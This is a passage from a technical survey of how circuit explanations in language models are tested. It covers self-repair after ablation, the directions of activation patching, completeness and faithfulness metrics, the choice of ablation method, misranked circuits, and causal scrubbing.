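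The experiments compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and recomputes everything after it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should normally be at least as large because ablating a layer also removes its output from what later layers receive.

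When the experimenters ablated one attention layer, two changes in later layers made up for part of the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. In the examples shown, ablating layer 18 strengthened layer 20. Later MLP blocks, which normally push down the model's preferred answer, did so less when the attention layer supporting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

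The two responses have different implications for what a circuit explanation should list. A backup does little until another part fails, whereas a component that pushes an answer down is always active, and the knockout only removes what it was counteracting. Rushing and Nanda (2024) illustrate this second case, known as erasure, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* with a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* even though no other component has taken over.

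Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements from whole layers on factual prompts to single attention heads on ordinary text. In one model, Pythia-1B, they ablated each head in turn over a million tokens of the model's training data. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that remains in the output after the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.3.

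They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was partial on average but varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the model compensated for almost nothing, and sometimes for more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without it. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the damage from removing them had no clear relation to that effect.

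Some of the compensation even occurred after heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP block could respond. It came from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the model computes its logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, then

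new logit = (old logit − the head's contribution) × *S*/*S*′.

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the number as rough. The rescaling is a side effect of arithmetic, whereas they had first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism. They suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be by-products of putting a model into states that no real input would produce.

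Most of the remaining traceable compensation came from small numbers of neurons in the MLP blocks, many of which perform erasure. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In one test on a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens. A list of everything that compensates for one head could therefore be very long, and would keep growing as researchers added prompts.

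Self-repair is usually partial, which helps researchers looking for a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose a good part of its measured effect and still stand out. Researchers may still wrongly include or exclude borderline components. Even if compensation is partial on average over ordinary text, it can be nearly complete on a narrow task, as the 5% drop in the IOI experiment shows. Self-repair also seems to vary with the kind of head, since Rushing and Nanda informally observed that later components do not compensate for previous-token and induction heads.

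More recent evidence suggests that something like erasure is routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran seven families of undamaged models on about 100,000 tokens. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what every other layer adds, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, which means that each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

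Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. The correction is learned during training. In a model from the OLMo family, it was absent after 5% of training but had begun to appear by 21%. Knocking out a layer in such a model leaves the next layer with less to correct, so the measured damage combines the loss of the layer and the loss of the correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so results from the IOI circuit, including the experiments on its backup heads, may be a poor guide to how knockouts behave in other models.

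### Why the direction of patching matters

Redundancy also explains why the two directions of activation patching, noising and denoising, find different components, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuits. Noising corrupts a component in a clean run, and denoising restores one in a corrupted run. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues worked out what each direction finds for three kinds of connection, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates.

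The table describes a tiny transformer built so that two heads feed one later component. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1. In the ADDER version, the heads output 1 and 1.5. The table gives the later component's output and how it changes when an experimenter intervenes on head A alone.

| Gate | A and B active | Only A | Only B | Neither | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
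| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Noising detects the heads of an AND gate but not those of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both detect the heads of an ADDER gate.

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts. A method that removes connections one by one, leaving out those that seem unnecessary, will discard the first head it tests in an OR gate. The other head then becomes essential, so the method keeps it. Which head appears in the published circuit therefore depends on the order of the search. A method that estimates the importance of each connection while all the others stay intact will find neither head.

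Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They classify a connection that only noising finds as part of an AND gate, one that only denoising finds as part of an OR gate, and one that both find as part of an ADDER gate. When they tried this on GPT-2 small, the OR gates they found in the IOI task almost always joined connections from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that these heads back each other up. The AND gates typically joined connections from heads with different functions.

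The classification mislabels ADDER connections if one direction yields many more connections than the other, so Chen and colleagues match the number of connections from each. They acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist, such as XOR, whose output is active only when exactly one input is. Real components also may not fit any one category. When later layers restore 70% of what an ablated layer contributed, the connection behaves partly like an OR gate and partly like an ADDER, and its label depends on the threshold the researcher sets.

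Chen and colleagues tested whether their circuits were more complete by removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring how much the output changed, rather than by using the incompleteness score. If a circuit contains every route, little of the behaviour should survive its removal. On three tasks, with the same number of connections, removing circuits found by combining noising and denoising changed the output more than removing circuits found by noising alone. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful.

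They prefer this test because incompleteness scores vary widely with the choice of *K*. For one standard search method, the average score over five random sets was 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6. With 30 sets the standard deviation was still 0.6, compared with 0.13 for removing the whole circuit. This is a reason to distrust an average over a few random sets, but not necessarily to give up the criterion, which concerns the worst set. Wang and colleagues also found nothing wrong using random sets, and found the failures only through a targeted search.

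Removing the whole circuit is in effect the case where *K* equals *C*. In the OR example, this test reveals a missing route because that route keeps working. It cannot reveal a missing head in an AND gate, because removing either head disables the gate. A circuit with only one of the two heads would pass, although it could not perform the task by itself. This follows from Chen and colleagues' own analysis, and it means the test makes sense only together with a test of faithfulness.

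### Putting a limit on what a search missed

A search can also miss a component because testing every one would take too much compute. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token position, and patching each one takes a separate run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) study attribution patching, which uses gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to small changes) to estimate the effect of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then patches only the components with the highest estimates.

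The estimates sometimes miss components with a large effect. This can happen when a head's attention is so concentrated that small changes make no difference but a large one would. It can also happen when a component's direct effect and its effect through later components nearly cancel, so that a small error in the estimate hides the remaining effect. Kramár and colleagues corrected for both problems in a version they call AtP\*, but could not guarantee that it finds every component with a large effect, so they added a check on the remaining components.

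The check takes the components that the estimates ranked too low to test, such as everything outside the top 1,024. It repeatedly picks a random subset of them, patches the whole subset at once, and records how much the output changes. After many rounds, it estimates each component's individual effect as the average change when the component is in the subset minus the average change when it isn't. A statistical test turns these estimates into a bound, such as 99% confidence that no leftover component has an effect larger than θ. More rounds give a smaller θ. In one trial, the bound settled after fairly few rounds near the largest effect the search had missed. In another, the search had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling.

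This is one of the few searches for circuit components that quantify what they may have missed. But the resulting number is reliable only if the effect of patching several components together is roughly the sum of their separate effects, which isn't true of redundant components. Suppose two leftover components form an OR gate worth 4 units of logit difference, and each random subset includes 1% of the leftovers. Patching either component alone has no effect. A subset that includes one has only a 1% chance of including the other, so the estimated effect of each is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The pair could easily pass the check, even though losing both would remove all 4 units.

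Even without redundancy, the bound applies to one component at a time, so many components with effects below θ could add up to a substantial part of the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that later components can compensate and hide a contribution from their measure of importance. The check would not count such a contribution as missed.

### Whether the criterion should also add parts

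Niels and Iván, who analysed Wang and colleagues' criteria while in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, object that the completeness criterion only removes parts of the circuit and never adds any. One would expect a test of completeness to show whether adding a component improves the circuit.

They also point out that *K* can be the empty set. The incompleteness score is then the difference between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that is not faithful cannot be complete either. In one of their examples, component A performs the task alone, and two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit with A and the +1 component gives wrong answers, so the criterion counts it as incomplete. Removing the +1 component makes the circuit complete, even though "incomplete" should mean that something is missing.

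The completeness criterion can detect that parts are missing, although the objection is right that a bad score does not tell a researcher what to add. Knocking out a set *K* of the circuit's components leaves everything outside the circuit running in the full model, including any parts the circuit is missing. In Niels and Iván's own example, a circuit with the main head but not its backup is faithful but fails the completeness test, because knocking out the main head harms the circuit but not the full model, where the backup still runs.

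Adding components without first knocking any out would work less well in such a case. In the OR example, a circuit with route 1 already scores 4, and adding route 2 leaves it at 4, so route 2 looks useless unless route 1 is removed first. A better procedure would be to find a set *K* that produces a large gap, knock it out of the circuit, and then add outside components one at a time to see which of them close the gap. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they knocked out the name movers and searched the damaged model for heads that had taken over. They did not do this for the sets that their greedy search found, so the components behind the score of 3.09 remain unidentified.

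Niels and Iván also ask whether a circuit should have to include its backups, and think one can argue either way. The backup heads do little on IOI sentences in the intact model, so an account of what normally happens could leave them out. But Rushing and Nanda found that some of the same heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been knocked out. "Backup" describes their role in one task, and an account of how GPT-2 small copies names in general would need to include them. Anyone who wanted to stop the model from completing IOI sentences correctly would also need to account for the backups, since disabling the three regular name movers leaves 95% of the logit difference in place.

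## Running the circuit alone, and what the score depends on

The incompleteness score compares a damaged circuit with a damaged model. Researchers more often report a simpler score, how well the undamaged circuit does the task alone. But the circuit's components normally take input from many components outside it. The experimenter must replace those missing signals with something, and this score depends partly on the replacement.

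### The standard test

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a common version of the test, for circuits that list connections (edges) as well as components. It uses pairs of prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The experimenter first runs the model on the corrupted prompt, here the one with "key", and saves every component's output. The model then runs on the clean prompt, except that every edge outside the circuit delivers the saved output instead of the current one. For a component *v*,

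input to *v* = sum, over all edges from earlier components *u*, of *i* × *z*(*u*) + (1 − *i*) × *z*′(*u*),

where *i* is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, *z*(*u*) is the output of *u* in the current run, and *z*′(*u*) is its saved output. A circuit with every edge gives an ordinary run on the clean prompt, and a circuit with no edges gives an ordinary run on the corrupted one. Most circuits are much closer to the second case. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that keep only 1–2% of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and still recover at least 85% of its performance.

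The last step is to compare the circuit's score with the full model's. Wang and colleagues did this by dividing one average by the other:

logit difference recovered = (circuit's average logit difference ÷ model's average logit difference) × 100%.

This is the source of the IOI circuit's published 87%.

Other papers subtract a baseline first. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use the formula

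faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the score on the task, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it scores the same as the model.

The two formulas agree only when the empty circuit scores 0. Suppose the model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, so the circuit recovers 75% of the logit difference. If the corrupted prompts call for the opposite answer, the empty circuit might score −4. The same circuit output would then give a normalised faithfulness of (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 87.5%.

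Either formula can give a score above 1 (100%). *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models read ambiguous sentences, reports an extreme range, with a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that scores above 1 occur when the components outside the circuit, taken together, push the answer down. The negative name movers would have this effect if a researcher left them out of the IOI circuit.

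Whether a higher score is better depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help the model do a task and for finding every part that affects its behaviour, so they defined a measure for each goal. Both measures compute faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The first takes the area under the curve, which rewards high scores. The second takes the area between the curve and 1, which penalises scores above 1 as well as below it. Only the second is suitable for judging completeness, because a circuit that outperforms the model must be missing parts that lower the model's performance.

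A circuit can score exactly 1 even if the model has redundant routes outside it, which knockouts reveal. *Sparse Transformer* reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Their faithfulness averaged 1.01, and 14 of them reached at least 0.95. But for five of the prompts, the right answer kept more than a fifth of its probability after the circuit was removed. Some papers call this second measurement "completeness". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

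### Six choices behind one percentage

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six decisions an experimenter has to make when running a circuit alone.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output (a node), one connection (an edge), or one path from input to output |
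| Replacement value | Zeros, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or the result of adding noise to the input |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the explanation leaves out |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices. Then they took the published IOI circuit and varied the choices one at a time.

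Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes still lets any two heads in the circuit communicate, even if the explanation includes no connection between them. Miller and colleagues removed those extra connections by ablating edges instead. The score rose to a median well above 100%, even though less of the model was left. The extra connections must have pushed the output away from the right answer on balance, at least under this kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because the edge test matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

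Replacing activations with values from single prompts instead of means also consistently lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of keeping each head active at the positions where the explanation places it, consistently lowered the score too.

The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. It was higher when the right answer was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen scores above 100% or below 0%, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

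Miller and colleagues found that mean ablation and patching from corrupted prompts gave very different results on a task about athletes, though Hanna and colleagues had expected them to be similar. In the task, Pythia-2.8B must name which of three sports a person plays. When every component was ablated to its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When the activations came from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because those activations carry information about the wrong sport. The published circuit also scored zero in this second test. Its discoverers were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a full circuit, so the score does not refute them.

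Scores still depend on the replacement method in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits for completing a Python function's documentation by replacing ablated activations with activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The results suggest that the choice of replacement matters more when more edges are ablated, and the circuits that stayed accurate after a change of method generally kept most of the graph. People most want small circuits because they are easier to understand, but the scores of small circuits probably depend most on the replacement.

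### Averages and single prompts

A faithfulness percentage also depends on when the researcher takes the average. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Circuit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circuit ÷ model | 200% | 50% | 125% |

The circuit seems to fall short of the model if we divide the averages (2 / 2.5 = 80%), but seems to exceed it if we average the two percentages (125%).

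Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the IOI circuit scored substantially higher. The middle half of the single-prompt percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent because the model's logit difference is sometimes close to zero. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%.

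The outliers are therefore partly an artefact of division, and a plain difference between the two scores would not produce such extreme values. The wide spread in the middle half of the scores is harder to explain this way. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences, and that high and low scores partly cancel out. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and later work on worst-case inputs has followed this recommendation.

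### The replacement partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that in many cases there is no single correct kind of ablation, because different ablations test for different tasks. They show this with a tiny transformer that wasn't trained. A tool called Tracr compiled a short program into its weights, so its workings are known exactly.

The program, X-Proportion, outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One edge runs from the input straight to the attention head in the second layer, and the model uses it only for the position of each token. Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. Resample ablation substitutes an activation from another input, which carries the same position information because the third token is in third place in every input. The substitution changes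 nothing, so the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information and the model fails, so the edge is included.

This disagreement had already distorted a comparison by Conmy and colleagues (2023), who used the program to test three algorithms for finding circuits. Their answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, and they failed to recover the full list. Miller and colleagues replaced the answer key with the edges needed under resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

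So even with complete knowledge of a network, we cannot say whether a list of its parts is complete until we have decided what counts as the task. The shorter list is complete if token positions are taken as given, but not if working them out is part of computing the proportion. The choice of ablation for IOI also depends on what counts as the task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that is taken as given and the question is only how the model picks the right name.

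The choice of corrupted prompt changes the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted IOI sentence contains a random new name, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one, which is not the same as producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore uses the same set of corrupted prompts for everyone.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit with a stated patching setting, so every score applies to that combination. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main results, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation to check whether the conclusions depended on the method.

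### Choosing the least harmful constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson say they think one kind of ablation is better justified than the others. They start from the view that an ablation should measure how well the model could have done on the task without the component.

Replacing a component's activation deletes information that later components need, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, the athlete prompts make the model answer as if the question were about someone else. A replacement can also be inconsistent with what the rest of the network has computed, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training, so the later layers may respond arbitrarily.

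Li and Janson want to count deletion and keep spoofing to a minimum. They require the replacement to carry no information about the current input, and among all such replacements they pick the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value *a* that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs *a*.

The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. There is no formula for *a*\*, so it is approximated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

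No other method that meets the requirement can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If *g*(*a*) is the average loss when the component outputs *a*, the best constant is the value of *a* that minimizes *g*. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular value of *a*, and resample ablation draws *a* at random, so its expected loss is an average of *g*(*a*) over many values. Neither a single value of *g* nor an average of several can be lower than the minimum. If three equally likely values give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, resampling among them gives 0.5 on average, while the best constant gives 0.2 or less.

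For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the rest of the loss under those three methods was due to spoofing. If so, most of the damage that researchers had attributed to losing a typical component came from the values they put in its place.

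Optimal ablation also made the published circuits look better. Li and Janson searched automatically for the best circuit of a given size and compared it with the ones people had found by hand. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the handmade IOI circuit and a loss 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. They found a similar result for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Both handmade circuits came from detailed study of the model, so Li and Janson take the smaller gap as a sign that optimal ablation measures the right thing. This argument assumes that the handmade circuits were good, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

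Optimal ablation settles which value to use but leaves open what counts as the task. The constant is the same for every prompt in the set, so it can supply any information that all the prompts share. In X-Proportion it could supply the token positions, and in IOI it might supply the information that a name should come next. A circuit could then pass without the components that normally provide this information. The experimenter also trains the constants to minimise the damage from ablation, which makes the method a lenient test of completeness. The constants are far less flexible than the network that got a worm's connectome to walk in a fly's body, but they are still fitted and still lie outside the circuit being tested.

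### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that varies with the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They used four tasks with published circuits in trained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than, and ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models with built-in circuits.

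Larger circuits tend to preserve more behaviour, so Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of the same size. They made variants of each published circuit by swapping some of its components for the same number from outside it, from a single component up to 75% of the circuit. They gave each variant two scores. The faithfulness score uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. The behavioural score, *Q*, is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, *Q* is the share of valid years.

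A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the lower *Q* has the better faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues computed faithfulness with three kinds of replacement but always measured *Q* with resampling. The table gives the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that were misranked under each kind of replacement.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
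| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym (predicting its letters) | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, choosing between circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation was worse than choosing at random. When a pair was misranked, the preferred circuit's *Q* was on average about 26 percentage points lower than the other's. Zero ablation was not always the worst choice, however, since mean ablation did more harm on IOI.

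Geng and colleagues then studied circuits found by four automated methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time. EAP is attribution patching applied to edges, and EAP-IG refines it by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Edge-SP trains a mask that determines which edges to keep. Each method produced up to 30 circuits per task, and the researchers again compared circuits matched for size. On the four tasks in trained language models, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness under resampling in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

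These reversals mostly involved circuits of similar quality. The average difference in *Q* within a misranked pair was between 0.9 and 2 percentage points, depending on the method. With 100 test prompts and three replacements for each, one point is about three answers out of 300. A researcher who followed the faithfulness score would often have picked a slightly worse circuit and only occasionally a much worse one. Scoring by logit differences or probability differences instead misranked about as many pairs.

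Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. One circuit may tolerate the replacements better than another without being a better account of what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on two separate sets of prompts, with a difference in *Q* of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the model's normal signals on some of the connections outside them. For 96 pairs, some choice of connections reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

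The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher. The figure of 96 makes the remedy look more reliable than it is, because the search tried up to 50 random choices of connections per pair and counted the pair as a success if any of them worked. Geng and colleagues present restoring the signals as a diagnostic rather than a better way to score circuits, since the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

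*Q*, the measure Geng and colleagues use, also tests the circuit in an altered network, because it scores the circuit's answers under resampling. The 53.4% for Greater-Than therefore means that zero ablation and resampling often disagree about which circuit is better, but it doesn't establish that resampling is right. When faithfulness also uses resampling, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in whether they count the whole set of probabilities or just the answer. Even then, a circuit can improve on one and get worse on the other. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without containing the real mechanism. Their results show that faithfulness can fail to pick the circuit that behaves more like the model on one fixed test, but they cannot show which circuit is closer to how the model works.

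Most of the published circuits did well on this measure. The IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99% of prompts and the InterpBench circuits on at least 97%. The published Docstring circuit agreed on only 34%, and several automated methods found circuits of the same size that did better.

### A circuit for in-context learning

All of these problems appear in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), one of the most detailed recent circuit explanations. The paper studies how a model learns a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. The prompt might pair complaints with the label "bar" and compliments with "foo", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 attention heads. Success is measured by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong label.

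According to Gao and Gao, heads in the middle layers record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads find the labels whose sentences match the new one and copy them. "Brake" heads make the most recent label less likely, which stops the model from repeating it. Gao and Gao assigned 67 heads to these roles and a few supporting ones. At the final position, they then kept only those heads and replaced the output of every other head.

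The circuit failed completely when the replacements were averages over ordinary text. With rare words as labels, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, compared with −0.83 when 67 random heads were kept and −0.82 when none were. However, these replacements were about 2.5 times further from the heads' usual outputs than averages over the task's own prompts would have been. Gao and Gao conclude that replacing about a thousand heads with such values put the model in a state where the test could no longer be used to distinguish one set of heads from another.

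The comparison with random heads exposed the problem. Other researchers use the same control to support their circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. When a circuit does no better than random ones, the control alone doesn't show whether the circuit or the replacement is the cause.

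Gao and Gao repeated the test with activations from other prompts of the same kind. By then they had tested the remaining heads one at a time and added 12 to the circuit, for a total of 79. This circuit kept 59% of the margin for rare-word labels and about half for symbol labels such as "foo" and "bar". With random sets of about as many heads, the margin was roughly zero or slightly above.

The score is sensitive to the choice of replacement. An early version of this test mistakenly took the replacement for each prompt from the next prompt in the file. For symbol labels, that prompt had the same set of sentences with a different pair of labels, so it followed the same rule and helped the circuit. The circuit's margin was 0.49 above the full model's with that replacement, but 0.28 below it with a properly matched one.

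Gao and Gao added 110 more heads after a further study that used ordinary words as labels. The resulting circuit of 189 heads, about a sixth of the total, was enough to do the task. They call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the heads outside the circuit in those layers no longer lowers the margin. However, the test covers only the final position. The model ran normally at earlier positions, including the steps that record what each label means, so the evidence for those steps comes from separate patching experiments.

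The 189 heads also did the task much better than the model does. For symbol labels, the margin rose from 0.55 to about 1.44, and for rare words it more than doubled. The heads still missing from the circuit therefore mostly reduce the margin, and an explanation of why the model's margin is no larger would have to include them. The 79-head circuit's margin was closer to the model's for both kinds of label.

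## Swapping activations that the explanation says are interchangeable

A faithfulness score tests which components an explanation lists, but not how it describes them. For example, redescribing one of the IOI circuit's negative name movers as a copy-suppression head left the circuit's score unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test the list and the descriptions together.

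An explanation of a circuit implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a head records only whether a name is a repeat, its activation from one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well in any other such sentence. In a single run, the experimenter makes every swap the explanation permits and measures how well the model still performs.

### From an explanation to a score

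The researcher first writes the explanation as two graphs and a mapping between them. *G* is the network's computation, divided into the parts that the explanation mentions. *I* is the interpretation, made of simple steps such as "is the first number above 3?". The mapping matches each step in *I* to a node in *G*, and any unmatched node in *G* counts as unimportant. The researcher may rewrite *G*, for example by splitting one activation into a sum of two, as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input.

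Each step in *I* groups the inputs by the value it has on them. Inputs in the same group are equivalent at the matching node. The mapping doesn't specify how the network encodes that value, so the experiment tests only whether the network treats the inputs within a group alike.

The experimenter starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that feeds into the current node, the experimenter draws a new input at random from those that are equivalent at that part under the explanation, then repeats the procedure from there. Parts that are unimportant under the explanation take their activations from an input drawn from the whole dataset. If several later components read the same part, each gets its own copy, so the copies can take activations from different inputs.

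Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues illustrate this in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* with a network that checks whether either of two numbers is above 3. Suppose the numbers are dice rolls. According to the explanation, component A checks the first die, component B checks the second, and component D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. For the roll (5, 2), the right answer is "yes", and the swaps could go as follows.

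1. D should hold "yes", so the experimenter picks another roll for which that is true, such as (1, 6).
2. On (1, 6), A should hold "no" and B "yes". The experimenter takes A's activation from a roll with a low first die, such as (3, 5), and B's from a roll with a high second die, such as (2, 4).
3. Any other input to A or B, such as a connection from the second die to A, comes from a random roll.

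The experimenter then compares the network's output with the right answer for (5, 2). If the explanation is correct, the network still outputs "yes", even though both dice have changed and the high number is now on the second die.

After many such runs, the experimenter calculates the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss) × 100%.

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when its outputs are paired at random with the right answers for other inputs. If we measure the dice network's loss as its share of wrong answers, the intact network has a loss of 0% and the shuffled loss is 37.5%. Three explanations would score as follows.

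| Explanation | Errors after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D as described above | 0% | 100% |
| Only A matters, and B is left out | 25% | 33% |
| All three parts, but A checks for a number above 4 | 12.5% | 67% |

Leaving out B causes an error when the first die is low and B's random replacement gives a different result from the original. The last explanation lists the right parts, so it would pass an ordinary faithfulness test. But it groups 4 with 1, 2 and 3, and swapping within that group sometimes changes the answer.

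Loss recovered can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not a true percentage. Suppose the model's loss is 0.2 and the shuffled loss is 1.0. A scrubbed loss of 0.1 gives 112.5%, and a scrubbed loss of 1.2 gives −25%. As with faithfulness scores, a value above 100% means the test removed something that hurt the model's performance. A negative value means the swaps hurt performance more than shuffling the answers did. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* therefore treats the measure as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. Barez and colleagues note the same problem with a related measure and suggest a version limited to values from 0 to 1.

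An explanation that treats the whole network as one important node also scores 100%, so the score is informative only when considered together with how specific the explanation is.

### Induction heads needed more than the textbook account

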